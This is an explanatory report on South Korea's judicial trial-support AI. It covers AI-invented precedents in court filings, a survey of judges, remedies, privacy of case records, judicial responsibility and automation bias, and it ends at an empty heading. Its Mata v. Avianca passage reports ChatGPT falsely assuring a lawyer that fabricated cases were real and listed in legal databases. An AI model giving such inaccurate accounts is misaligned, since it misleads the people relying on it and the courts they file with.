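The KT consortium shouldn't see the test questions in advance, since its engineers could tune the system to them without making it better at anything else. *TriBench-Ko* is less suitable as an acceptance test because its questions and answers are public and KT staff helped write it. The courts could publish the method, the scores and a few sample questions, and keep the rest private for testing the next version.

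## Can it help with precedents invented by AI?

The trial-support AI system can help in part, by showing a judge what a real precedent decided, but no report describes it as checking the citations in the parties' briefs. Judges can already check whether a case exists more simply and reliably by looking up its number on a public web page.

The false precedents in this section come from litigants and lawyers, often after a commercial chatbot's hallucination, and not from the court's own system.

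### What lawyers have filed

A lawyer in a case at the Daegu High Court cited a Supreme Court precedent that did not exist. When the court asked for clarification, the lawyer cited another nonexistent case. The Straits Times, which took the story from the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo, did not explain where the second citation came from, but presumably the lawyer used the same chatbot again.

An American lawyer did something similar in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, citing six nonexistent precedents from ChatGPT in a brief. According to 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다*, the lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it answered that they were and that two legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, had them. 정 writes that asking the AI again is not verification. The lawyer opened neither database, and the court imposed a $5,000 penalty.

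At the Ulsan District Court, a lawyer cited a Supreme Court precedent that had nothing to do with the argument. The lawyer later admitted finding it with Google Gemini and not reviewing the content properly. The precedent was presumably a real case, since The Straits Times calls it "unrelated" rather than nonexistent. A lawyer in Gwangju made the same kind of mistake with a statute, citing Article 451 of the Civil Procedure Act for something it does not say. The article exists, but it lists the grounds for reopening a final judgment.

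Some judges now note in their judgments when a party has cited false precedents. In April 2026 a panel of the Seoul High Court, hearing a dispute over the return of a deposit, noted that three case numbers in the defendant's appeal brief appeared not to exist. The panel put this in a footnote, Financial News reported. The Seoul Southern District Court went further in an investment case, ruling for the plaintiff and writing that the defendant's claims relied on precedents that do not exist.

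### The time it takes to check

One judge in Seoul told The Straits Times that they used to note nonexistent cases in footnotes, but now find so many that they flag them in brackets in the main text. The judge has to check every cited case, which takes longer than before. Another judge complained that the review takes too long because the lawyer may simply have mistyped a citation.

A nonexistent case takes longer to deal with than a real one because a failed search doesn't prove that the case was invented. The search also fails if a lawyer swaps two digits in a real case number, so the judge has to look for the case by its date or subject, or ask the lawyer and wait for a reply.

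Reading a cited case takes much longer than looking up its number. If a brief cites 12 cases, and a judge needs one minute to look up each number and ten minutes to find and read the relevant passage, the lookups take 12 minutes and the reading takes two hours. These figures are illustrative because the courts have not published an estimate of the time they lose. The other side's lawyer has to do the same work, and a client usually pays for it.

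### The October 2026 survey

The Supreme Court surveyed judges from 6 to 16 October 2026 to learn how common false citations were before it prepared countermeasures, as 이데일리 reported that month. The survey covered judges who handle civil, family and administrative cases. The Korea Herald gave these results:

| What judges had seen in their cases | Judges | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent precedents | 196 | 80.7% |
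| False precedents | 159 | 65.4% |
| False or nonexistent laws and regulations | 41 | 16.9% |
| False or nonexistent theses and publications | 10 | 4.1% |

The Korea Herald does not define "false" here. The word most likely refers to real cases that the brief describes incorrectly, since the survey counted nonexistent precedents separately. At least 112 judges had seen both kinds, because 196 and 159 add up to 355 and the percentages are based on only 243 judges.

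That number is 243, the only whole number of which 196 is 80.7%, and it also fits the other three rows. But The Korea Herald reported that the survey covered 360 judges, and neither it nor the Korean coverage accounts for the other 117.

The simplest explanation is that only 243 judges answered this question. 김's headline figure of 81% fits this, since it is 80.7% rounded up. Alternatively, the 243 may be the judges who had encountered false citations of any kind, with the survey then asking them for details. The Korea Herald's wording suggests this, but 243 out of 360 is 67.5%, which doesn't match the article's opening claim of eight in ten.

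Even if none of the other 117 judges had seen a nonexistent precedent, the share would fall only to 196 out of 360, or 54%, which is still a majority of the judges in the survey. Judges who were annoyed by false citations may have been more willing to respond, which would push the figures up. The survey also doesn't show what proportion of briefs contain invented cases, because it counts a judge who saw one the same as a judge who sees one every week.

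### Did 164 judges cite false precedents?

The Korea Herald also wrote that 164 judges "said they themselves have cited false precedents", which is almost certainly a translation error. 이데일리's *판사 10명 중 8명 “AI가 지어낸 가짜 판례 받아봤다”* (2026) reported that the false citations came in filings from the parties themselves as well as from lawyers, and its headline describes judges as receiving fake precedents. The Korean for "the parties themselves" (당사자 본인) contains a word for "oneself", which a translator could easily have applied to the judges.

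164 judges had probably seen litigants cite false material, and 136 had seen lawyers do it. The Korea Herald gives the second figure as 57.6%, which implies that 236 judges answered. On the same base, the 164 would be 69.5%. The two groups add up to 300, so at least 64 of the 236 judges must have seen both.

Remedies may be less effective when people sue without a lawyer, because they may not know where to look up a judgment and have no professional licence to lose.

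### Remedies and their status

A task force that the National Court Administration had set up in November 2025 proposed a set of measures on 31 March 2026. Lee (2026), in *Fake precedents generated by AI could lead to full litigation costs*, described most of them on the day. By December 2026 they stood as follows:

| Measure | Whom it can reach | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Public case-number checker | Anyone who uses it | In operation since February 2026 |
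| Order to pay litigation costs | Litigants and possibly lawyers | Available, case by case |
| Limits on arguing from the brief | Litigants and lawyers | Available, case by case |
| Naming the false citation in the judgment | Litigants and lawyers | In use |
| Request to the Korean Bar Association for discipline | Lawyers | Available, case by case |
| Fine for a false citation | Lawyers, perhaps litigants | Proposed; needs a change in the law |
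| Duty to disclose AI use and verify its output | Litigants and lawyers | Proposed; needs a change in court rules |

Lee reported that a court could order a party that files AI output without checking it to pay all or part of the costs if the filing causes delay or unnecessary expense. The losing party usually pays the costs of a South Korean civil case, so such an order matters most when the party that cited false precedents wins and would not normally have to pay.

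Fines and the disclosure duty had not taken effect when the Supreme Court published its survey on 2 November. 이데일리 reported that day that the court was working on a legal basis for fines, and no later report describes either measure as adopted. Nearly 92% of the judges surveyed wanted some institutional measure. The options included fines, verification requirements, and discipline for lawyers who repeatedly cite false information.

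The disclosure duty may be easier to introduce than fines, because it would go into the Rules of Civil Procedure, which the Supreme Court issues itself, while fines need an amendment by parliament. But disclosure alone would not save judges much work. If most lawyers use AI and admit it, judges can't use the statement to identify which briefs need closer checking, and careless lawyers may not admit it. The duty to verify is the more useful half of the proposal, because it makes the person who chose the citation responsible for checking it.

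The reports differ on whom the fines would cover. The Straits Times described fines for lawyers, while Lee wrote more generally that false citations could lead to fines. If the law covers only lawyers, it will miss the group that more judges in the survey had seen citing false material. But fining a tenant who trusted a chatbot is harder to justify than fining a lawyer, so a costs order or a warning may suit such cases better.

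Nobody knows how often courts use the powers they already have. In reply to the lawmaker Kim Han-kyu, the National Court Administration said in October that it does not count cases with false citations, disciplinary requests and their outcomes, or costs orders. According to Financial News, there may still have been some, since each court decides for itself. The administration posted the March measures on the courts' internal noticeboard but issued no guideline, because it thinks judges should weigh the facts of each case and the effect of the false material.

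That is a fair reason not to fix the penalties in advance, since a first mistake differs from the Daegu lawyer's second invention. But the courts should still count the cases. Without figures, they can't tell whether the existing sanctions deter anyone, and parliament will have to decide on fines without knowing whether costs orders would have been enough.

The Ministry of Justice has made even less progress on its own guideline for legal AI services, which would also deal with false precedents. A committee met five times between February and July 2026, but by late October the ministry had not decided whether to publish anything.

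### Existence and support

A judge who checks a citation has to find out whether the case exists and whether it supports the argument. A database can answer the first question. Anyone can enter a case number on the Judicial Information Disclosure Portal, the courts' public website for judgments, and a notice appears if no such case exists. Entering the three numbers from the Seoul High Court brief brings up that notice. The portal would presumably have flagged both of the Daegu lawyer's citations too, and the lawyer could have used it before filing.

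It would not have caught the Ulsan citation if that precedent was real, and it would not have helped with the one in Gwangju because it doesn't cover statutes. An invented case number can also match a real case. South Korean courts number their cases in sequence, so a made-up number within the range that a court has already used may well belong to an unrelated lawsuit. A number that doesn't exist is therefore strong evidence of a false citation, unless it was mistyped, but finding the number does little to show that the citation is genuine.

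Software can also compare the court and date in the brief with those in the database, and search the judgment for any sentence the brief quotes. These checks would still miss a wrong paraphrase of a real case.

Somebody has to read the judgment to check whether it supports the point it is cited for. In the hypothetical lease example, suppose the tenant's lawyer cites Judgment B to claim the deposit from the seller. The case number is right and the judgment did allow such a claim, but the full bench has since overruled it. A judge will catch this only by knowing the later case law or researching it.

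### Where the trial-support system fits in

The system is designed for this last kind of research. Choi's report on the launch does not mention checking citations. The Straits Times describes only what material the system contains, although its article is about false precedents and introduces the system right after the planned fines, which could give the impression that it detects them. Since the pilot doesn't read briefs, it can't notice a false citation by itself, and the judge has to type something in.

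A judge could ask the system the legal question without mentioning the brief. If the lawyer presented a case as the leading authority and the system doesn't list it, the judge has a reason to look more closely. The judge could also ask what the cited case decided, then open the judgment and compare it with the brief. If the system's summary is accurate and links to the right paragraph, this could take considerably less than the ten minutes in the earlier illustration.

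The system is a poor way to find out whether a case exists. Its collection may not include an ordinary district court judgment from 2009, for instance, so a failed search doesn't prove that the lawyer made the case up. It may also return a similar case that the judge mistakes for the cited one. The number checker is better because it doesn't search for the closest match.

The same caution applies to the prompts in the judges' guidebook for checking citations with commercial AI. A chatbot that opens an official database can be useful, but relying on one that answers without looking the case up repeats the mistake in *Mata*. 정 recommends checking directly against official sources that a cited case exists and what it says.

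The phase that reads case records could do more by pulling every case number out of a brief, looking each one up, and showing the judge the relevant paragraph next to the sentence it is supposed to support. The first two steps don't need a language model. No published list of the planned functions includes this. The closest planned function is the later check of draft rulings, but The Korea Times described that as looking for logical errors and awkward phrasing in the judge's own text.

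Even a very good checker for judges would catch a false precedent only after somebody had filed it, because the people who write the briefs can't use the trial-support system. The AI judgment search that the courts are planning for the public might do more to prevent false citations, particularly among people without lawyers, if they use it instead of a chatbot.

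## Whose records does the system use, and how are they protected?

The pilot searches judgments, and later phases would add the complaints, briefs and other documents that people file in lawsuits. The project plan covers 7,243,781 judgments and other records, which the contractor has to prepare so that AI can search and learn from them. According to the lawmaker Kim Dong-ah's office, the National Court Administration has not done the privacy assessment that the courts' own rules require. This criticism looks well founded for the later phases, but much less so for the pilot.

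### What the records contain

Kim Dong-ah released the figure in October 2026 with the project's budget. 최 names judgments, complaints and briefs as examples of the records but gives no breakdown. The mix matters because the courts remove names from judgments before publishing them, while a brief normally contains everything the party wrote.

A brief in a divorce case may describe an affair, and an injury claim usually comes with medical records. Parties can also put somebody else's details into the record without that person's consent. Korean Law Demystified!'s *Supreme Court* (2025) describes a damages case in which a lawyer filed a photo of a contract showing another person's name, resident registration number (the national identity number), address and phone number. That person sued the lawyer and won in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court ruled that filing the document as evidence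 was justified. The ruling protects people who use personal details to argue a case, but it does not settle whether a court may later use the same document to train AI.

| Material | Typical personal details | In the pilot? | Later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court precedents | Few in the published copies | Yes | Legal research |
| Lower-court judgments | Names and private facts, unless the system uses anonymised copies | Yes, reportedly every ruling since 2013 | Legal research |
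| Complaints, answers and briefs | Names, addresses, health, money, family life | No | Summaries and issue analysis |
| Over 400 hours of courtroom recordings and transcripts | Voices and testimony | No | Presumably speech to text |

No source specifies whether the pilot shows judges the original judgments or anonymised copies. This matters for the privacy dispute because properly anonymised judgments pose much less risk.

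It is also unclear why old briefs need to be searchable. To summarise a case, the software has to read that case's file. Its developers may also want thousands of old briefs for training and testing, but a judge has no obvious need to search briefs from other lawsuits. If a judge found an argument or a fact in one, the parties could not answer it unless the judge told them about it. The plan 최 describes covers both search and training, but 최 does not report who could search which files.

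### Finding a person's address

The plan also includes a function that extracts a particular person's address and contact details from litigation records. The Korea Times reported that the function is meant to help deliver court documents, for example when a landlord has moved since signing a lease but a bank document in the file shows the new address.

The same function could help somebody find a person who is hiding. Someone who has fled a violent partner may have given a new address to a court in a custody case, and a court employee who knows the partner could look it up. The software could also select the wrong person with the same name. The court might then send the papers to the wrong home and, in the worst case, rule against a defendant who never heard about the lawsuit.

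The function's danger depends mostly on how many files it searches. Within one case, it finds what the clerk handling that case could already read, but across millions of records, it could be used to find almost anyone who has been to court. 최's wording could mean either, although delivering documents usually requires only the narrower search. The courts could limit the function to the case at hand and to the staff who deliver its documents, and record every search. Neither 최 nor The Korea Times mentions any such limits.

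### Did the project need a new privacy assessment?

In a privacy impact assessment, an institution works out how its use of personal data could harm people and how it will prevent that. According to Kim Dong-ah's office, the National Court Administration did not do a separate one for the AI project because a 2022 assessment of the new electronic litigation system had found no problems. The office argues that the courts' rule on protecting personal information requires an assessment of the changed parts whenever a system's operation changes.

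최 paraphrases the rule without quoting it or giving an article number. No public reply from the National Court Administration has surfaced, so its position is known only from its critic's account. The general law on personal data is the best available guide to which side is right, although the courts' own rule may differ.

Article 33 of that law, translated in Prighter's *Privacy Impact Assessment*, requires the head of a public institution to assess certain risky collections of personal data. Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Personal Information Protection Act* counts the courts' administrative bodies as public institutions. The decree in Prighter's *Object of Privacy Impact Assessment* applies the duty to collections an institution sets up, operates or modifies that hold sensitive or personally identifiable information on at least 50,000 people.

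The court's records almost certainly pass that threshold. Even if only one in ten of the 7.24 million records held such information, the total would stay below 50,000 people only if each person appeared in more than 14 of those records on average.

The National Court Administration might argue that the general law does not cover case files. Asia Business Daily's *Using Court Judgments for Personal Use* describes a Supreme Court ruling that a court is not a "personal information handler" under the law when it does judicial rather than administrative work. The defendant had attached a copy of a judgment from an earlier case to a filing in a new lawsuit, and the lower courts had fined him 700,000 won for misusing personal information.

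But the National Court Administration runs computer systems and does not decide cases. The courts' own privacy guideline, amended in 법원공보 (2019), the judiciary's official gazette, lists it as a body that handles personal information. The national privacy regulator also fined it in January 2025 over stolen court documents. The National Court Administration would find it hard to claim that preparing millions of files for an AI contractor is judicial work.

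Its reliance on the 2022 assessment is more reasonable. The AI project involves many of the same documents, about the same people, held by the same institution. If the new software did no more than display those documents to staff who could already open them, the old assessment would cover much of the risk.

The project goes well beyond that. The courts' strategy plan for it dates from 2025, so nobody could have examined its design in 2022. Under the decree in Prighter's *Criteria for Privacy Impact Assessment*, an assessment considers the type of data, the number of people, the chance of a breach and the safeguards against it. Copying millions of files into a new search index, giving contractors access to them and building an address finder all affect the chance of a breach, even if the documents stay the same.

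Since 5 September 2025, impact assessments by public institutions have had separate criteria for training AI and for operating it, according to MLex's *South Korea adds AI-specific privacy checks to impact assessments for public institutions* (2025). One criterion is whether the institution has a legal basis for using the data. The criteria took effect after the courts signed with KT but before the pilot opened. They may not bind the courts directly, but they cover issues that the 2022 assessment probably did not.

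Kim Dong-ah's argument is weaker for the pilot. If the pilot searches only anonymised judgments, it may have changed very little about how the courts handle personal data. The lawmaker's office also describes the rule as covering only the changed parts, so the courts would not have to reassess the whole electronic litigation system.

The courts should do the assessment for briefs and recordings before the contractors start work on them, because it could change which files the contractors receive and in what form. 최 does not report how many of the records the contractors have already processed.

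### May the courts train AI on old case files?

People filed these documents so that a court could decide their case. South Korean law in principle bars using personal data for a purpose other than the one it was collected for, according to a May 2026 Shin & Kim note on a bill to relax the rule for AI development. The National Court Administration could argue that better tools for judges serve the original purpose. That argument is convincing when the software summarises a brief for the judge hearing the case, but less convincing when a company trains a model on the brief years later.

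The law is becoming more permissive. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the national privacy regulator, reported in *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) that the National Assembly passed an amendment in August 2026 creating a lawful basis for using personal information to develop AI in the public interest. A system meant to reduce trial delay might qualify, but developers would have to meet certain conditions, according to Shin & Kim's note on the committee version. There is no report that the courts plan to rely on the amendment.

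Since 2019, the courts' own guideline has required them to process personal information anonymously if they can achieve their purpose that way, even when they collected the information lawfully. A model can learn to summarise a lease dispute from a brief that calls the parties "Tenant" and "Landlord", and developers could test the address finder on invented addresses. Recordings are harder to anonymise, because a voice can identify a speaker even after software has removed every name. Shin & Kim report that companies often find anonymised audio and video too poor for training.

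Kim Dong-ah's office also complained that the rules for destroying the data after the project ends are not public. The guideline requires a privacy officer to confirm that a collection has been destroyed and to record this in a register. It also requires courts to log third-party requests to use personal data for another purpose. These general rules are sensible, but a litigant can't learn from them what will happen to the contractors' working copies or to a model trained on the documents. Deleting a brief from the search index would not remove its influence from such a model.

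### What the court network does not prevent

Running the system on the court network keeps its data from commercial AI providers, but hackers who break into the network could still reach it. Hackers stole 1,014 gigabytes of court documents and exposed the personal information of up to 18,000 people, according to MLex's *South Korean court administration hit with privacy fine after massive data leak* (2025). The National Court Administration had left ports open between its internal and external networks. It received fines totaling 213 million won, then about US$146,000.

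정 reported that the courts' monitoring system detected more than twice as many hacking attempts from January to August 2026 as in the same months of 2025. These were attempts, not break-ins, and part of the rise could come from better detection.

The security equipment that the courts failed to buy in time was mainly meant to stop attacks that overload the electronic litigation portal and the Supreme Court's website, so it would probably have done little to protect case files from theft. A more relevant gap is that the AI-based security system the Supreme Court planned in December 2025 still had no construction date when News1 reported on it in October 2026.

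The network also offers little protection against misuse by authorised users. An employee curious about a neighbour's divorce could already misuse an ordinary search, but would need a name or case number. Searching by description makes this easier. The usual safeguards are to restrict each user to the files they need and to check the search logs for unusual patterns. The courts have not described how they do either for the pilot.

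Contractors pose a different problem because they need access to build the system. LBox, a member of the KT consortium, collects lower-court judgments that the courts do not supply, anonymises them and provides them to law firms, according to 비즈한국's *Judgments are Money*. A full set of rulings since 2013 would be very valuable to that business. There is no report that LBox has received such a set or misused any court data. The contract should still rule out commercial reuse, and the courts could publish that clause without revealing anything secret.

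Personal details could also turn up in an answer about another case. Suppose a judge asks about unreturned deposits, and the system finds a judgment that includes a tenant's name and the address of the flat. A summary might repeat both, and a careless user could copy them into a new document. The courts can reduce this risk by masking names before the search, or by having the software exclude any file the user isn't allowed to open.

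Such controls work less well on a model trained on the files. If the model has memorised a phone number from a brief, it may produce the number for any user, whatever files that user is allowed to open. This is a good reason to mask the documents before training, not just before showing them. The KT project includes software for removing personal information, and the Council of Europe's *Privacy and data protection* describes such tools as useful for hiding identities systematically. However, a masking tool delivered in the project's last phase would come too late for files already used in training.

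### Who can read judgments?

Judges can reportedly search every ruling since 2013, but almost nobody else can. The Supreme Court of Korea states that anyone may obtain judgments by visiting a court or applying through its website. But 비즈한국 reported that the courts have withheld most lower-court judgments from the public, except those that set a significant precedent or attracted media attention.

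The two accounts probably describe different kinds of access. Applying for a judgment helps a person who already knows which one they want, but it is much less useful to a tenant who wants to know how courts have treated a hundred similar deposit disputes.

Lawyers partly get around this by paying for judgment search services. Most spend tens of thousands of won a month (tens of US dollars) on them, 비즈한국 reported, and use similar cases to advise clients and draft complaints. A person who sues without a lawyer may therefore face an opponent who has read many more judgments and a judge who can search even more. If an unpublished judgment influences the judge but does not appear in the decision, neither side can argue that the earlier case was different or wrongly decided.

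The ruling Democratic Party has proposed opening more lower-court judgments. The Korean Bar Association wants lawyers to have access first. It argues that personal details will leak even from anonymised judgments, and that full publication could leave the legal market to whoever has the most capital. Legal technology companies want the judgments open to everyone, because they could use them to build services that draft simple complaints or predict outcomes.

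Lawyers and companies both have a commercial interest in the result. Giving lawyers priority would protect an advantage they already have over the public, while full publication would give companies free raw material. The bar association is right that removing names is often not enough, but its proposal would only limit how many people see the personal details, and it would not help litigants without a lawyer.

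In July 2025 the judiciary's own AI committee recommended expanding access to judgment data for AI training, according to MLex's *South Korean judicial panel urges broader access to court data for AI training* (2025). Access for training does not necessarily let the public read the judgments. A company could receive a large collection under licence while an individual still had to apply for judgments one at a time.

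The public search system that the National Court Administration announced on 9 June 2026 would help individuals more directly. It would take questions in everyday language, 이데일리 reported, and search lower-court judgments, according to the news agency Newspim.

How much this narrows the gap will depend on the size of the collection. If the system searches only the 60,000 or so lower-court decisions on the existing public site, it will make them easier to find but leave most judgments out of reach. A much larger collection would be more useful, but it would also make people easier to identify, because someone could type in what they know about a neighbour's inheritance dispute and find the anonymised judgment. Before opening the search, the courts should therefore check that names have been removed and test whether users can find known individuals from the facts of their cases.

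## Who is responsible when a judge uses the system?

The judge is responsible. The Supreme Court's rule for the pilot leaves the final review and judgment of every answer to the user, as Choi reported. An appeal court can correct a ruling based on a bad answer, but the parties may never learn that the judge used the system. The rule also depends on judges continuing to check the system's answers, which could get harder as those answers improve.

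### What the Constitution requires

South Korea's Constitution would require something like this rule even if the court had never announced it. Article 101 gives judicial power to courts made up of judges. Article 103 requires judges to rule independently, according to their conscience and in conformity with the Constitution and statutes. Article 27 gives citizens the right to be tried by judges qualified under the Constitution and statute.

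None of these articles rules out a research tool. Judges already rely on commentaries and judicial researchers, and supporters of AI can cite Article 27, which also promises a speedy trial. The difficulty starts when software supplies the decision and the judge only approves it.

Lee Ho-sun, a law professor at Kookmin University, told The Korea Times that AI could reach conclusions in summary cases that call for a largely mechanical assessment, which would free more judges for full trials. That might be constitutional if a judge read each file and was prepared to disagree. A judge who approved hundreds of such conclusions a week would not really be deciding the cases. Small claims would be a particular worry because the judgment may leave out the reasons, so a losing party could not tell whether the judge had thought about the case at all.

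The pilot does not decide cases without human supervision, and CEPEJ has had no reports of courts using software that way. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, written for the Australian state of Victoria, would prohibit AI for judicial decision-making but allow supportive uses. South Korea's rule makes roughly the same distinction, which is blurry in practice because a tool can influence a decision without making it, for example by putting one precedent at the top of the screen and another on the second page.

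### If the judge relies on a wrong answer

When a judge makes a mistake while using the system, usually the only consequence is a reversal on appeal. Under the Supreme Court's settled case law, the losing party can get damages from the state for a judge's legal mistake only in exceptional circumstances, such as an improper purpose or a serious breach of the standards the law sets for judges. Missing a precedent that the system failed to show would hardly qualify, though signing AI-written reasoning without opening the file might. The courts can also discipline a judge for neglecting duties, but only impeachment or a prison sentence can remove a judge from office.

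"Legal distortion" has also been a criminal offence since March 2026. Judges and prosecutors who intentionally misapply the law to benefit or harm someone face up to ten years in prison, according to Verfassungsblog's *Judging the Judges* (2026). The offence covers only criminal cases and exempts reasonable interpretation and discretion, according to a note by the law firm Shin & Kim, *2026 사법제도 대변혁에 따른 기업 경영의 새로운 리스크와 대응* (2026). A judge who carelessly trusted a bad summary would lack the necessary intent.

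That may not be much comfort, because anyone can file a complaint. People reported 1,256 judges, prosecutors and other legal officials in the first six months, according to Seoul Shinmun's *‘법왜곡죄’ 고발된 판검사 1256명… 6개월 만에 재판·수사 차질 우려* (2026). 이데일리 reported that Kim Dae-woong, head of the Seoul High Court, told parliament in October that the offence was making judges more cautious and that its abstract wording encouraged groundless complaints.

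The offence could affect how judges use the system in two ways. A judge who fears a complaint may prefer whatever precedent the system lists first, since following it looks safe. The judge also has a reason not to admit using AI, because an angry defendant could complain about it. Both effects are guesses, but they follow fairly naturally from what judges have said about the offence.

The user-responsibility rule doesn't mention the people who build and run the tool. A judge can compare a summary with the cited judgment, but can't tell when the index is out of date. Only the National Court Administration and the KT consortium can find and fix such faults. Holding judges responsible for their own rulings is reasonable, but the administration should answer for the tool's known weaknesses, which requires testing the tool and telling judges the results.

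### Guidelines and the AI Basic Act

A study group of judges wrote the judiciary's main written guidance on AI. According to MLex's *Guidelines on using AI in courts adopted in South Korea* (2025), the guidance covers the basics of AI, principles for developing and adopting it, and cautions for judges who use it or hear cases involving it. The group welcomed AI as a way to make courts more efficient and easier for litigants to use, but treated it as only one means of serving the judiciary's core values. A study group can't bind other judges, so these guidelines are presumably advice, like the later guidebook on commercial tools.

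Parliament's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, exempts AI used solely for national defence or security, but not AI used by courts. However, its main duties apply to "AI business operators", meaning those who develop AI or offer products and services that use it as part of the AI industry. KT clearly meets this definition. The definition can include state bodies, but it is unclear whether it covers the National Court Administration, which provides the tool only to its own judges and staff.

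The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI. To count as high-impact, a system must be capable of seriously affecting life, physical safety or basic rights, and must also serve one of the areas on the Act's list. The list includes energy, health care, nuclear facilities and the analysis of biometric data in criminal investigations. It does not name trials. Two entries come close:

- Judgments or evaluations with a major effect on a person's rights and duties. The Act's examples are hiring and loan screening.
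- Decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as deciding who qualifies for a public service.

The pilot probably falls outside both entries, since it finds law and does not evaluate a person or decide a claim. It would be much harder to exclude a later function from the first entry if it analysed the evidence against a defendant or drafted the judgment. An operator that is unsure can ask the science ministry for a ruling. If the system did count as high-impact, the operator would need a risk management plan, human oversight, documentation and, as far as technically possible, an explanation of how it reaches its results.

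The European Union's AI Act explicitly lists as high-risk the systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. The Korean pilot fits that description quite well. CEPEJ reports that the main duties will apply from December 2027 and include assessing the effect on fundamental rights before a court uses the system. The Act exempts tools that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, so a simple search engine might be exempt. Still, a court in the EU would have to presume that the same tool was high-risk, while a South Korean court can presume that it is not.

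### Will judges keep checking?

Lee Ho-sun told The Korea Times that judges may verify the output at first, but over time they could come to depend on AI-generated conclusions without cross-checking them, and their judgment could erode. The well-organised rulings that law professor Chung Tae-ho considers essential could add to the problem by reducing the system's errors, which would give judges less practice at finding them.

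Guidelines in other countries also rely on human review. American guidelines for judges, published in February 2025 and reproduced in Texas Bar Practice's *Responsible AI Use for Judges*, require a human to verify the accuracy of AI output in every case. Experiments testing how well people do this have had mixed results.

The most encouraging study tested a tool built like the pilot. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned American law students to do six legal tasks with a research tool that retrieves sources, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or with no AI. The retrieval tool raised productivity by about 38% to 115% in the tasks where it made a clear difference. Students who used it produced about as many hallucinations as those without AI, while o1-preview led to some extra ones. This suggests that retrieval and ordinary checking can keep invented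 material out of legal work, but it is less reassuring about relevant precedents that the tool fails to find.

A second trial took place in a real court in Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge received a risk score for a newly arrested defendant. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) found that the score did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that letting the score decide alone would have been worse. The judge was therefore a useful safeguard against a poor tool. But the score was a simple points system, and a judge may find a fluent paragraph with citations much more persuasive.

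The most worrying evidence comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in AI, were given six written cases. One group could consult correct recommendations from ChatGPT, while the other group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. The average diagnostic score was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

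That gap of about 12 points is an average over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 23 points. The doctors evidently rejected many of the bad recommendations, since accepting all of them would have cut their scores roughly in half. But they accepted some, despite their training and their knowledge that AI makes mistakes.

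None of the participants were Korean judges. A judge usually has more time than a doctor in a timed exercise, and has opposing lawyers who point out mistakes. The trials were also too short to test Lee's claim that checking fades over months. They do show that a warning to check the answers is a partial safeguard.

A more accurate system could mislead judges more often if they check its answers less carefully. In the earlier illustration, 14.5% of answers are unsound. If judges catch 80% of those, 2.9% of all answers mislead a judge (0.145 × 0.20). If KT improves the system until only 5% of answers are unsound, but judges relax and catch only 30% of them, the share that mislead a judge rises to 3.5% (0.05 × 0.70). These catch rates are invented. The courts could measure real ones by giving volunteer judges practice questions with some faulty answers mixed in, but they should not do this in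 live cases.

On a three-judge panel, the associate judge who drafts the judgment may be the only member who saw the system's answer. The presiding judge then reviews a draft that reads like a colleague's research and doesn't show which paragraphs started as an AI summary. A short note to the panel listing the questions asked would fix this with little effort.

### What can the parties find out and contest?

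No published South Korean rule requires a judge to tell the parties about using the system. The courts are considering a duty to disclose AI use, but it would apply to people who file documents. On 30 November 2026 an assembly of judges elected by their colleagues called for quick changes to the rules on careless AI-written filings, according to 아이뉴스24's *'조희대 탄핵'에 법관대표들 제동…"재판독립 뿌리째 흔들어"* (2026). The judges also asked the National Court Administration for more support against the legal distortion offence. The resolutions in that report do not deal with judges' own use of AI.

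There is a respectable argument for this asymmetry. Judges don't disclose which commentaries they consulted or what a judicial researcher suggested. The law keeps a panel's deliberations secret, partly so that judges can try out an argument and drop it. The judgment itself gives reasons that anyone can challenge, at least outside small claims. England and Wales take a similar view. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), judges are personally responsible for what they produce in their name but generally don't have to describe the research behind a judgment.

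CEPEJ puts more weight on openness. Its second report on AI in the judiciary describes its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) as calling for transparent, verified and cautious use of language models. One general principle of South Korea's AI Basic Act is also that people seriously affected by an AI system should be able to get a meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind its result, where technically and reasonably possible. A litigant could try to rely on this principle, but it does not set out a procedure for lawsuits.

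A notice in every case would probably do little good for a tool that only finds law. If most judges used the system, the notice would appear in most cases, and the parties would learn nothing from it about their own. It would be more useful to publish what the system searches, how often it misses a governing precedent, and which areas of law it handles badly. A lawyer who knew that the system was weak on recent tax amendments could make sure to cite them.

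A source that the system brings up may influence the judge's thinking, but the parties can contest it only if it appears in the hearing or the judgment. Article 136 of the Civil Procedure Act requires the court to let the parties comment on a legal point that they have clearly overlooked, however the judge learned of it. In the hypothetical lease dispute, suppose both sides argue from Judgment B and the judge finds through the system that the full bench has overruled it. The judge should raise this before ruling, so that the tenant can argue that Judgment A does not apply or bring a claim against the buyer.

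An appeal court would review the judgment rather than the search behind it. In a civil case, the first appeal re-examines the facts and the law, and the final appeal to the Supreme Court deals with errors of law. A judgment based on Judgment B would be wrong whether the judge found Judgment B through AI or in an old textbook. A correct and properly reasoned judgment would presumably be upheld even if the judge had relied heavily on the system.

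A party could still argue that no judge had really decided the case. As Verfassungsblog describes, a party can now take that constitutional objection to the Constitutional Court. It would be very hard to prove, because the best evidence would be the system's logs, and no published rule gives parties access to them or sets how long the courts must keep them.

Appeals also protect against the tool's mistakes less than they seem to, because judges at every level use the same system. Suppose two judges each have a 10% chance of missing the governing case. Both will miss it 1% of the time if their misses are independent, but the figure could be close to 10% if they rely only on the same index and ask similar questions. Lawyers reduce this risk when they do their own research with other tools, so the risk is greatest where neither side has a lawyer.

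### When the software reads the briefs

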